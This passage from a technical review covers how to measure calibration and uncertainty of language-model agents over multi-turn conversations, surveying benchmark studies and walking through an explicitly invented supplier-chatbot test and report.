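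Overconfidence at each step can matter much more than correlation between errors. Lin and colleagues had Qwen2.5 32B answer 150 chains of four unrelated GSM8K questions, with each chain in a single context. The product of its stated confidences averaged 0.84, but it got all four questions right in only 42% of chains. Multiplying its actual accuracy on each question would have given 0.37, which is only slightly too low. However, errors have little chance to spread between unrelated questions, so this experiment was bound to find a weak correlation.

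The correlation mattered more in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks where each action changes what the agent can do next. The researchers used a planning program to find the shortest route to the goal and marked a step as wrong if it made that route longer. For Qwen3.5 9B, the product of the step accuracies over the first 20 steps was 0.49, but the true chance of making no wrong step was 0.62. Over 50 steps, the product was 0.14 and the true chance was 0.27.

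### Adding up uncertainty over a trajectory

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, give a general formula that adds uncertainties instead of multiplying confidences. They describe a trajectory as a series of actions (A), observations (O) and environment states (E), which include the conversation so far and the database. If uncertainty, U, is entropy or the negative log of a probability, then:

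U(trajectory) = U(E₀, O₀) + sum over turns of [U(Aᵢ | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁) + U(Oᵢ | Aᵢ, Eᵢ)]

The first term covers the task and the user's opening request. Each turn adds the agent's uncertainty about its action and the unpredictability of the reply from the user or tool. Earlier methods are special cases of this formula. For example, a test on single questions usually keeps only the uncertainty of the answer given the question.

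The sum is exact because each term takes the earlier turns into account. But it measures how predictable the trajectory was, not how likely it was to succeed. If an agent could equally well begin by asking for a name or an order number, its uncertainty about the first action is high, but the task is no more likely to fail. Questions with several valid answers have the same problem. Asking the customer a question also adds to the total, although the reply may make success more likely. Oh and colleagues sketch a version that subtracts the information gained from such actions, but they do not test it.

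The observation terms are also hard to estimate. When the researchers used the agent's own model to estimate how predictable the customer's messages were, the estimates differed markedly from those of the model playing the customer.

Their tests therefore used only the agent's actions. GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 attempted each retail and telecom task in tau2-bench once, and the researchers averaged each of three common scores over each trajectory. The table shows how well each average separated successes from failures, measured by AUROC.

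| Model and tasks | Success rate | Negative log-probability | Entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi K2.5, telecom | 96% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

Many of these figures are close to the 0.5 expected from chance. Only GPT-4.1's scores on telecom had a statistically significant correlation with success. The last row means little because it is based on just four failures. Average uncertainty didn't clearly separate successful from failed trajectories at any point. On telecom, it fell more sharply towards the end of the failed trajectories, which shows that an agent can become more confident in its actions while failing.

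Labels for individual turns would show where these scores go wrong, but few datasets have them. Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 agent benchmarks and found that only four label every turn, while ten label intermediate milestones. Labeling is slow because some trajectories run to more than a hundred steps, and an annotator may need hours just to understand a task's rules. Lin and colleagues point out that the outcome alone is enough to check an agent's forecasts of final success. Step labels are needed to check confidence in single actions and to find the step that caused a failure.

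### Which single-answer methods carry over

Bouchard and Chauhan ran the broadest of these comparisons, testing GPT-4o mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 9B and MiniMax-M3 on BFCL-v4 and the three sets of tau2-bench tasks. Each model attempted every task once with almost no randomness, and the researchers tested how well different scores predicted whether that attempt succeeded. Three further attempts with more randomness supplied the samples for methods that measure agreement.

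The table takes the highest AUROC in each group of methods for each combination of model and dataset, then averages these figures.

| Methods | Extra work per task | Average of the best AUROCs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the agent's actions | None | 0.628 |
| Agent's assessment of its own trajectory | One model call | 0.691 |
| Agreement on which actions to take | Three more attempts | 0.705 |
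| Agreement between closing messages | Three more attempts, plus comparisons by a small model | 0.603 |
| Agreement on the outcome | Three more attempts, plus three calls to a model judge | 0.686 |

The averages favor groups with many methods, because they use each group's best result. Even with at least twelve versions, token probability came second to last.

**Token probability** was unreliable because the result depended on how the researchers combined the turns. For Qwen3.5 9B on telecom, the probability of the agent's action had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over all turns and 0.23 when taken from the first turn alone. The lowest average token probability of any turn worked well for GPT-4o mini on retail (0.72), but on telecom it was usually higher for failed tasks than for successful ones (0.24). Of 240 results for these methods, 91 were below 0.5, which is chance level. Adaptations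 of SAUP, a more elaborate method that gives some steps more weight than others, didn't help, averaging about 0.43 on tau2-bench.

Self-assessment was the best low-compute method in most settings. After the agent's last action, the model read the transcript and judged whether the task had succeeded. With P(True), the AUROC was 0.75 to 0.85 on BFCL-v4 but only 0.23 to 0.66 on airline tasks.

**Agreement between attempts** worked best when it was measured on the agent's actions rather than its final message. One simple score is the number of action types that two attempts share, divided by the number that appear in either. If one attempt looks up an order, issues a refund and sends a message, while another looks up the order, makes an exchange and sends a message, they share two of four types and score 0.5. This score ignores the details of each action, such as which order the agent refunded.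 A model judge can instead decide whether two attempts reached the same outcome, and its verdicts closely matched the results of comparing the final databases.

As with single answers, agreement is a poor sign of success when the model keeps making the same mistake. Across tau2-bench, the judge considered 95% of pairs of successful attempts equivalent, 22% of pairs with one success and one failure, and 40% of pairs of failures. On telecom, where GPT-4o mini succeeded only 11% of the time, the agreement score had an AUROC of 0.34. Some of the disagreement may come from the simulated customer, who can respond differently in each attempt.

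Small samples make it hard to say which method was best. The 95% interval around an AUROC typically extended about 0.10 in each direction when there were at least 20 successes and 20 failures, and about 0.17 in the eight combinations with fewer of either. On airline tasks, the best agreement method scored higher than the best self-assessment method for all five models, but the interval for the difference excluded zero only for Qwen3.5 9B (0.87 against 0.43). Even that comparison is biased toward agreement, because the best agreement method was picked from six and the best self-assessment method from two.

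### How much the number of turns predicts

Failed trajectories tend to be longer, so Bouchard and Chauhan also tested the number of turns as a predictor of success on tau2-bench, ranking shorter trajectories as more likely to succeed. Turn count had an average AUROC of 0.66 over the 15 combinations of model and task type. The judged-outcome score averaged 0.68 on the same tasks but needed three more attempts and three calls to a judge. For MiniMax-M3 on airline tasks, successful trajectories averaged 11.7 turns and failed ones 19.2. Turn count had an AUROC of 0.78 on those tasks, higher than every confidence method tested.

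A confidence score might still add information that length doesn't. The researchers compared the two but didn't test them together, so their results don't show whether it does.

The total number of turns is known only when the task ends. Comparing it with the confidence scores was fair here because they also used completed trajectories. A system that must raise a warning during a task can use only the number of turns so far.

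### Checking the forecast at every step

Lin and colleagues tested forecasts that an agent makes while it works. Qwen2.5 32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions by searching for Wikipedia articles, taking at most six steps per question. At each step, it gave its confidence in the current action and the probability that its final answer would be right. It answered 66% of the questions correctly.

The researchers proposed trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE) to score these forecasts. It pairs each step's forecast with the final outcome and computes ordinary ECE over all the pairs.

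The 300 trajectories gave 954 pairs and a TC-ECE of 0.125. The figures for each step show what this total hides.

| Step | Trajectories that reached it | Mean forecast of success | Share that succeeded | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.490 | 0.657 | −0.166 |
| 2 | 299 | 0.634 | 0.659 | −0.025 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.842 | 0.680 | +0.163 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.624 | 0.345 | +0.278 |
| 5 | 29 | 0.559 | 0.276 | +0.283 |
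| 6 | 15 | 0.453 | 0.133 | +0.320 |

The agent was underconfident at the start and increasingly overconfident later. Across all 954 pairs, the signed gap averages only about +0.01 because these errors cancel out. The agent's forecasts fell after step three, but the success rate fell faster because most of the trajectories that lasted that long were going to fail.

Computing calibration error separately for each step, as ECE@T does for each turn of a conversation, is less informative than the signed gap. Among steps with at least 30 pairs, the worst error was 2.3 times the pooled error. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster simulated on the same trajectories had a typical ratio of 2.2, because small groups inflate ECE. The signed gap is less affected by sample size.

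Recalibration can make the pooled figure misleading. Fitting one order-preserving curve to the forecasts from all steps lowered TC-ECE to 0.028 but increased the gap at step six from +0.320 to +0.414.

The agent's forecasts gave a monitor little information beyond the step number. The researchers compared them with a fitted model that predicted success from the number of steps so far. The step model's TC-ECE was 0.046, better than the agent's 0.125, and its AUROC was 0.562, slightly worse than the agent's 0.591. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The step model had an advantage in calibration because it learned from labeled trajectories and the agent's forecasts did not.

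### Longer tasks and a stronger model

Two-thirds of the HotpotQA trajectories had exactly three steps, which gave forecasts few steps over which to drift. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the test on ALFWorld, with a limit of 50 steps. Qwen3.5 9B made 512 attempts at 134 games, and Llama 3.1 8B made 416 that the researchers could analyze. They also gave the original 300 HotpotQA questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

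In the table, "early" means the first two steps on HotpotQA and the first ten on ALFWorld. "Late" means step four onwards on HotpotQA and the last ten steps on ALFWorld.

| Model and task | Early gap | Late gap | AUROC of forecast | AUROC of step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, HotpotQA | −0.10 | +0.29 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +0.25 | +0.61 | Higher than step count | 0.495 |
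| Qwen3.5 9B, ALFWorld | −0.12 | +0.42 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | +0.30 | +0.83 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

In all four tests, the forecasts were more overconfident late in the task than at the start. More accurate agents weren't always better calibrated. Gemini answered 72% of the questions correctly, compared with 66% for Qwen2.5 32B, but its TC-ECE was twice as high, at 0.248. The estimate of Gemini's overconfidence late in the task is uncertain because it comes from only 13 forecasts.

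Gemini's forecasts ranked successes above failures better than a step count did, by a statistically significant margin, because its trajectories were so short that the step count was almost useless. On ALFWorld, the step count was clearly better than the forecasts, because successful attempts finished early and failed ones ran towards the limit.

The ALFWorld comparison penalizes the forecasts more than it appears to, because AUROC compares forecasts from different steps as well as different attempts. Llama's average forecast rose from about 0.6 in the first ten steps to at least 0.83 in the last ten, when no more than 17% of the remaining attempts went on to succeed. Its highest forecasts therefore came mostly from attempts that were about to fail, which helps explain an AUROC below 0.5. As with the turn counter on the clue datasets, computing AUROC separately at each step would better test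 whether the forecasts add any information.

Llama's results also show how recalibration can hide a useless score. After recalibration, its TC-ECE was below 0.001, but its AUROC was 0.498, no better than chance. Almost every forecast had become 11%, the share of all forecasts that came from successful attempts. That share is lower than the 32% of attempts that succeeded because failed attempts last longer and contribute more forecasts.

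On ALFWorld, the agents' confidence in single actions was instead too low on average throughout the task. For Qwen3.5 9B, the gap grew from −0.23 early on to −0.31 late in the task. An agent can therefore be underconfident in its next action but overconfident about finishing the task, so a test has to check the two scores separately.

Lin and colleagues present these experiments as a demonstration of how to run such a test, not as a ranking of methods. They ran the long tasks in a single simulation with only small open models, and tested the one leading commercial model only on short questions. They also lost three of Llama's 16 batches because the planning program took too long, which may have removed some of the harder situations.

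### Training a score on completed trajectories

Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), a 2026 method, learns to predict an agent's success from features of its whole trajectory, from the overall course to small-scale stability. According to Lin and colleagues, its developers tested it on eight benchmarks with several models and agent systems. They reported both calibration and ranking results, including on tasks outside the training data.

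TC-ECE accepts any forecast of success, so it could be used to evaluate HTC. Lin and colleagues left HTC out of their experiments because they would have had to reimplement it, and the results might have reflected their version more than the original. Their study therefore doesn't show whether HTC predicts success better than a step count.

### When a warning is useful

A forecast is most useful before the agent has used up its chances to recover. In the ALFWorld attempts that contained an error, the first error came on average about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5 9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama 3.1 8B. Both models' confidence in the action at that step averaged about 0.85. In roughly 60% of these attempts, the agent later got as close to the goal as it had been before the error, but no more than 10% succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the steps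 used up in recovering.

The probability of failure is also not enough to decide when to step in. What matters is how much stepping in would help:

benefit of stepping in = expected result if someone steps in − expected result if the agent continues

Two agents can have the same perfectly calibrated forecast of failure even if stepping in would help only one of them. Suppose each has a 40% chance of failing. The first is about to change a booking, and asking the customer a question would cut its chance of failing to 10%. The second has already sent an email to the wrong person, and the email can't be recalled, so stepping in wouldn't improve its chance of success.

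## Designing a multi-turn uncertainty test

Designing a multi-turn test starts with identifying the decision that the confidence score will inform. In a hypothetical example, a parts supplier's chatbot uses four messages from a customer to work out which pump they need. The system then orders the pump if the chatbot's confidence is at least 0.9 and otherwise passes the case to a person. This rule makes the fourth turn the most important. Under the cost-weighted score described earlier, one wrong order cancels out nine right ones. Results for this rule may not apply to a supplier that orders at 0.6, so testers should also publish the raw confidence scores.

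Testers next choose whether to score each turn or each whole conversation. Scoring every turn shows where confidence goes wrong, but the chatbot has to give an answer the tester can mark at every turn. Scoring whole conversations takes only one label and one score per conversation, but 200 conversations provide only 200 cases and don't show when an error began. For an agent, the whole task is often the only unit with a clear result, though testers can compare forecasts the agent makes during the task with that result, as Lin and colleagues did. The supplier's test can score every turn because the chatbot always has a best guess.

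### Fixed or live histories

A multi-turn test can use a fixed history, where every model reads the same earlier messages and replies, or a live history, where each model reads its own earlier replies. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a set of long Chinese conversations, measures the effect of this choice by comparing 17 model configurations on the same tasks with three kinds of history. The table gives average scores in percent.

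| Task | Model's own replies | GPT-5.5's replies | User messages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember a detail from early on | 44.3 | 53.4 | 41.2 |
| Track values that the user keeps revising | 61.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| Hold back until a condition is met | 56.5 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

On the memory tasks, GPT-5.5's replies helped because they restated the detail. On the revised values, models did as well with no replies as with GPT-5.5's, which suggests that their own earlier replies had misled them. Fixed histories also hid differences between models. On the memory tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash 13.8 with their own replies, but 66.3 and 54.3 with GPT-5.5's. Each figure comes from one run and one judge, so small differences mean little. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026), GPT-4o attributed at least 70% of multi-turn errors to the tested model's earlier responses, and a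 fixed history would hide many such errors.

A compromise is to replay recorded user messages while the model writes its own replies. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used replays to measure the effect of the model's replies. In 2,973 conversations, the researchers replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model answer again. On tasks with a right-or-wrong result, this fixed 51% of the failures but made 15% of the successes fail. Replays can't show whether a real user would have reacted differently to the new replies. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) adds that a recorded user reply such as "that one" makes no sense if the agent has asked a different question.

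Fixed histories are better for comparing models, because every model sees the same evidence. Live histories give each model a different test, but they can still be used to compare estimators fairly, because every estimator can score the same conversations from one model. Running both doubles the work, but the difference in signed gap between the two shows how a model's own replies affect its overconfidence.

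### How far to trust a simulated user

A test that doesn't replay recorded user messages needs someone to play the user, and a language model is the cheapest choice. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulators acted as customers on 165 tasks from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulated customers were more polite, gave more information at once and complained less. An agent whose confidence averaged 0.78 with both kinds of user would look calibrated with the easiest simulator but be overconfident by 14 percentage points with people.

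The choice of simulator also affects the agent's measured success rate. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. On tasks where it had failed all five simulated attempts, it succeeded 31% of the time with real American users. Some of that rise is expected because the researchers picked those tasks for their low scores. But on tasks with 60% success in simulation, the agent succeeded only 39% of the time with people. It also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%), so a confidence score that is calibrated on average could still be miscalibrated for one group.

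Checks on simulated users can miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal or approving broken work. Three existing sets of checks, including one adapted from *SimulatorArena* (2025), each caught only five or six. None caught a simulated user that favored one agent, a fault that changed the agents' ranking. The team's own checks caught all ten, but the team had also chosen the faults.

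The most practical safeguard, which the tau-bench study recommends, is to run the full test with simulated users and repeat a smaller part with people. That part should cover every kind of task and include easy and hard cases. Researchers should report whether the main conclusions stayed the same.

### Writing the user turns

The clue and pushback tests described earlier each reward a different fixed habit, so a good test includes four kinds of user turn. In the supplier's case, suppose the first message leaves four equally likely pumps, A to D, and the right one is D. According to the prompt, the customer's neighbor is right half the time and otherwise names one of the other three pumps at random. Any one of the last three messages in the table could follow the helpful one.

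| Kind of turn | Message | Ideal response |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | "It was made after 2020," which rules out A and B | C or D, with confidence 0.50 |
| Empty | "I bought it in a sale." | No change |
| Wrong | "My neighbor says it's pump A." | No change, because the date rules out A |
| Correctly corrective | "My neighbor says it's pump D." | D, with confidence 0.75 |

If the neighbor named pump C instead, confidence in C should also rise to 0.75, even though C is wrong. The chatbot would be responding correctly to the evidence, and over many conversations such answers should be right three times in four.

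Before seeing the chatbot's answer, the tester should decide whether the neighbor will be right. If the neighbor spoke up only after mistakes, any suggestion would reveal that the chatbot was wrong. The tester can also copy the conversation at each point and send each copy a different message, as Caiqi Zhang's team did with placebo hints, so that the replies being compared follow an identical history. In 200 four-turn conversations, testing three alternatives to the helpful message at turns two, three and four adds 1,800 replies to the original 800. These replies show only the chatbot's immediate reaction, so a test of lasting effects has to continue the copied conversations.

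### Marking answers and collecting confidence

Part numbers can be marked exactly at every turn. If the task needs a model judge, the tester should audit it separately at each turn, because a change in its error rate would look like a change in calibration. For example, a judge might accept no wrong answers but reject 5% of right answers at turn one and 15% at turn four. If true accuracy were 0.40 at turn one and 0.80 at turn four, measured accuracy would be 0.38 and 0.68. The judge's errors would add 2 points of false overconfidence at turn one and 12 at turn four.

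The result of an automatic check can also differ from the user's view of whether a conversation succeeded. In the tau-bench study, people judged that 71% of the conversations that failed the automatic check were successful, and that 33% of those that passed were failures or only partial successes. Which label to use should depend on the decision being made. A supplier that wants to avoid wrong orders needs the result of the check, while one that wants to predict complaints needs the customer's judgment.

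The tester should ask for confidence in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the question and the score don't influence later replies. The tester should also collect the score before the user's next message, which might reveal the result. Bouchard and Chauhan therefore ended the transcript at the agent's last action when they asked for its self-assessment. Stated confidence takes one short reply per answer, or 800 replies in the main test, while self-consistency with 20 samples per answer takes 16,000.

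### An example with 200 conversations

In the supplier's invented results, all 200 conversations run for four turns, and each message adds a useful clue. Accuracy rises from 0.40 at turn one to 0.55, 0.70 and then 0.80. Mean confidence rises faster, from 0.30 to 0.50, 0.75 and then 0.95. The signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) is only about +0.01 over all 800 answers, but it rises from −0.10 at turn one to +0.15 at turn four.

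At turn four, half the answers have a confidence of 0.99 and half 0.91, so the system orders all 200 pumps. Forty are wrong, so the score is 160 − 40 × 9 = −200, compared with 0 if the system had passed every case to a person.

### Why to resample whole conversations

Answers in one conversation tend to be right or wrong together, so 800 answers hold less information than 800 separate questions would. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard formula for this effect:

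design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of turns per conversation, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same conversation. With four turns and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1.9, so the 800 answers provide about as much information as 420 independent ones. The loss of information can be much larger. Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the standard error on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, tripled after a correction for this grouping.

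To fix this, the tester applies the bootstrap described earlier to whole conversations. In each repetition, they draw 200 conversations with replacement, keep all four turns of each, and recompute every figure in the report.

*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) used this method on 202 conversations with 11,639 turns, and *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does the resampling. A correlation of 0.3 widens the 95% margin on the supplier's overall signed gap from about ±3 points to ±4. It narrows the margin on the change in the gap between turns one and four from about ±9 points to ±7, because differences between conversations partly cancel out.

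If several conversations come from one question, the tester should resample questions instead. The method also needs enough groups. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 for standard corrections, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual formulas fail on small tests even when corrected for grouping.

*Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) points out that resampling conversations does not show how much the results would change if the tester ran them again. A simulated user adds to this variation, because a different second message can change everything that follows. *Found in Conversation* (2026) ran 10 simulations of each of 103 instructions, then resampled the instructions and the simulations within each one. This accounts for variation both between instructions and between runs, but takes ten times as many conversations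 as running each instruction once.

Adding questions reduces variance more than rerunning the same ones. In an example by Miller, where difficulty is spread evenly, running every question a second time cuts the variance by a third, while doubling the number of questions halves it. Bouchard and Chauhan reduced the noise by setting the simulated customer's temperature to zero, but this tests only one version of each customer and may not remove all the randomness. When Li and colleagues retested 60 of their largest effects at temperature zero, only 43 had the same direction in all three runs.

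When some conversations end early, those that continue are a smaller, selected group, as in the pushback tests, and resampling can't correct for the selection. If only 40 of the supplier's conversations reached turn four, the margin of error on that turn's gap would rise from about 6 points to 12. If the conversations can't all run to the same length, the report should give the number left at each turn and show results from earlier turns separately for the conversations that reached the end.

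### A one-page report

The top of the page describes the test:

- **Decision:** order the pump after turn four if confidence is at least 0.9.
- **Unit:** the turn, with intervals from resampling whole conversations.
- **History:** the chatbot's own replies, with recorded customer messages.
- **User turns:** helpful clues, plus copies with empty messages and suggestions, half of them right.
- **Marking:** exact match on the part number.
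- **Confidence:** a stated percentage, collected in a separate copy.

The results below are invented. "Tested" marks a metric that researchers have already used at separate turns or steps. "Adapted" marks one they have tested on separate answers or in a slightly different form, and "proposal" marks one that has not yet been tried.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | All | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
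| Conversations | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | – |
| Accuracy | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.613 | – |
| Mean confidence | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.625 | – |
| **Calibration** | | | | | | |
| Signed gap | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.15 | +0.01 | Tested |
| 95% interval for the gap | −0.17 to −0.03 | −0.12 to +0.02 | −0.01 to +0.11 | +0.09 to +0.21 | −0.03 to +0.06 | – |
| Brier score (constant's score) | 0.24 (0.24) | 0.23 (0.25) | 0.20 (0.21) | 0.18 (0.16) | 0.21 (0.24) | Adapted |
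| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.71 | Tested |
| Confidence change after an empty turn | – | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.06 | +0.04 | Tested |
| Signed gap after suggestions | – | +0.08 | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.14 | Proposal |
| **Conservativeness** | | | | | | |
| Signed gap, more confident half | −0.10 | −0.03 | +0.05 | +0.16 | +0.02 | Proposal |
| Errors among answers accepted at 0.9 | None accepted | None accepted | None accepted | 20% | 20% | Adapted |
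| Coverage, with a 90% target | 95% | 92% | 89% | 84% | 90% | Adapted |
| Average set size | 5.8 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 3.3 | Tested |
| **Interpretability** | | | | | | |
| Reading error, in points | 12 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 11 | Proposal |
| Effect of showing the score on the reliance gap, in points | +9 | +8 | +6 | +1 | +6 | Adapted |

On almost every measure, the problem at turn four is not visible in the "All" column. The Brier score is better than a constant's overall, but not at turn four. Coverage meets its target overall but misses it by six points at turn four. The overall AUROC of 0.71 is higher than at any single turn because both accuracy and confidence rise during the conversation. A baseline that gave every answer the mean confidence for its turn would reach 0.68, even though it could not distinguish between conversations. At turn four, the chatbot's AUROC is 0.55, with a margin of about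 0.09, so the results do not establish that its confidence ranks the final answers better than chance.

The interpretability rows are the most expensive because they require a reader study, and their results depend partly on calibration. Someone who understood percentages perfectly but took the turn-four scores at face value would still have a reading error of 15 points. The supplier should therefore recalibrate those scores on separate conversations before it redesigns the display. Lower scores would prevent many of the wrong orders, but a strictly increasing rescaling would leave the AUROC at 0.55, so the system would still need a better estimator to identify the orders worth placing.
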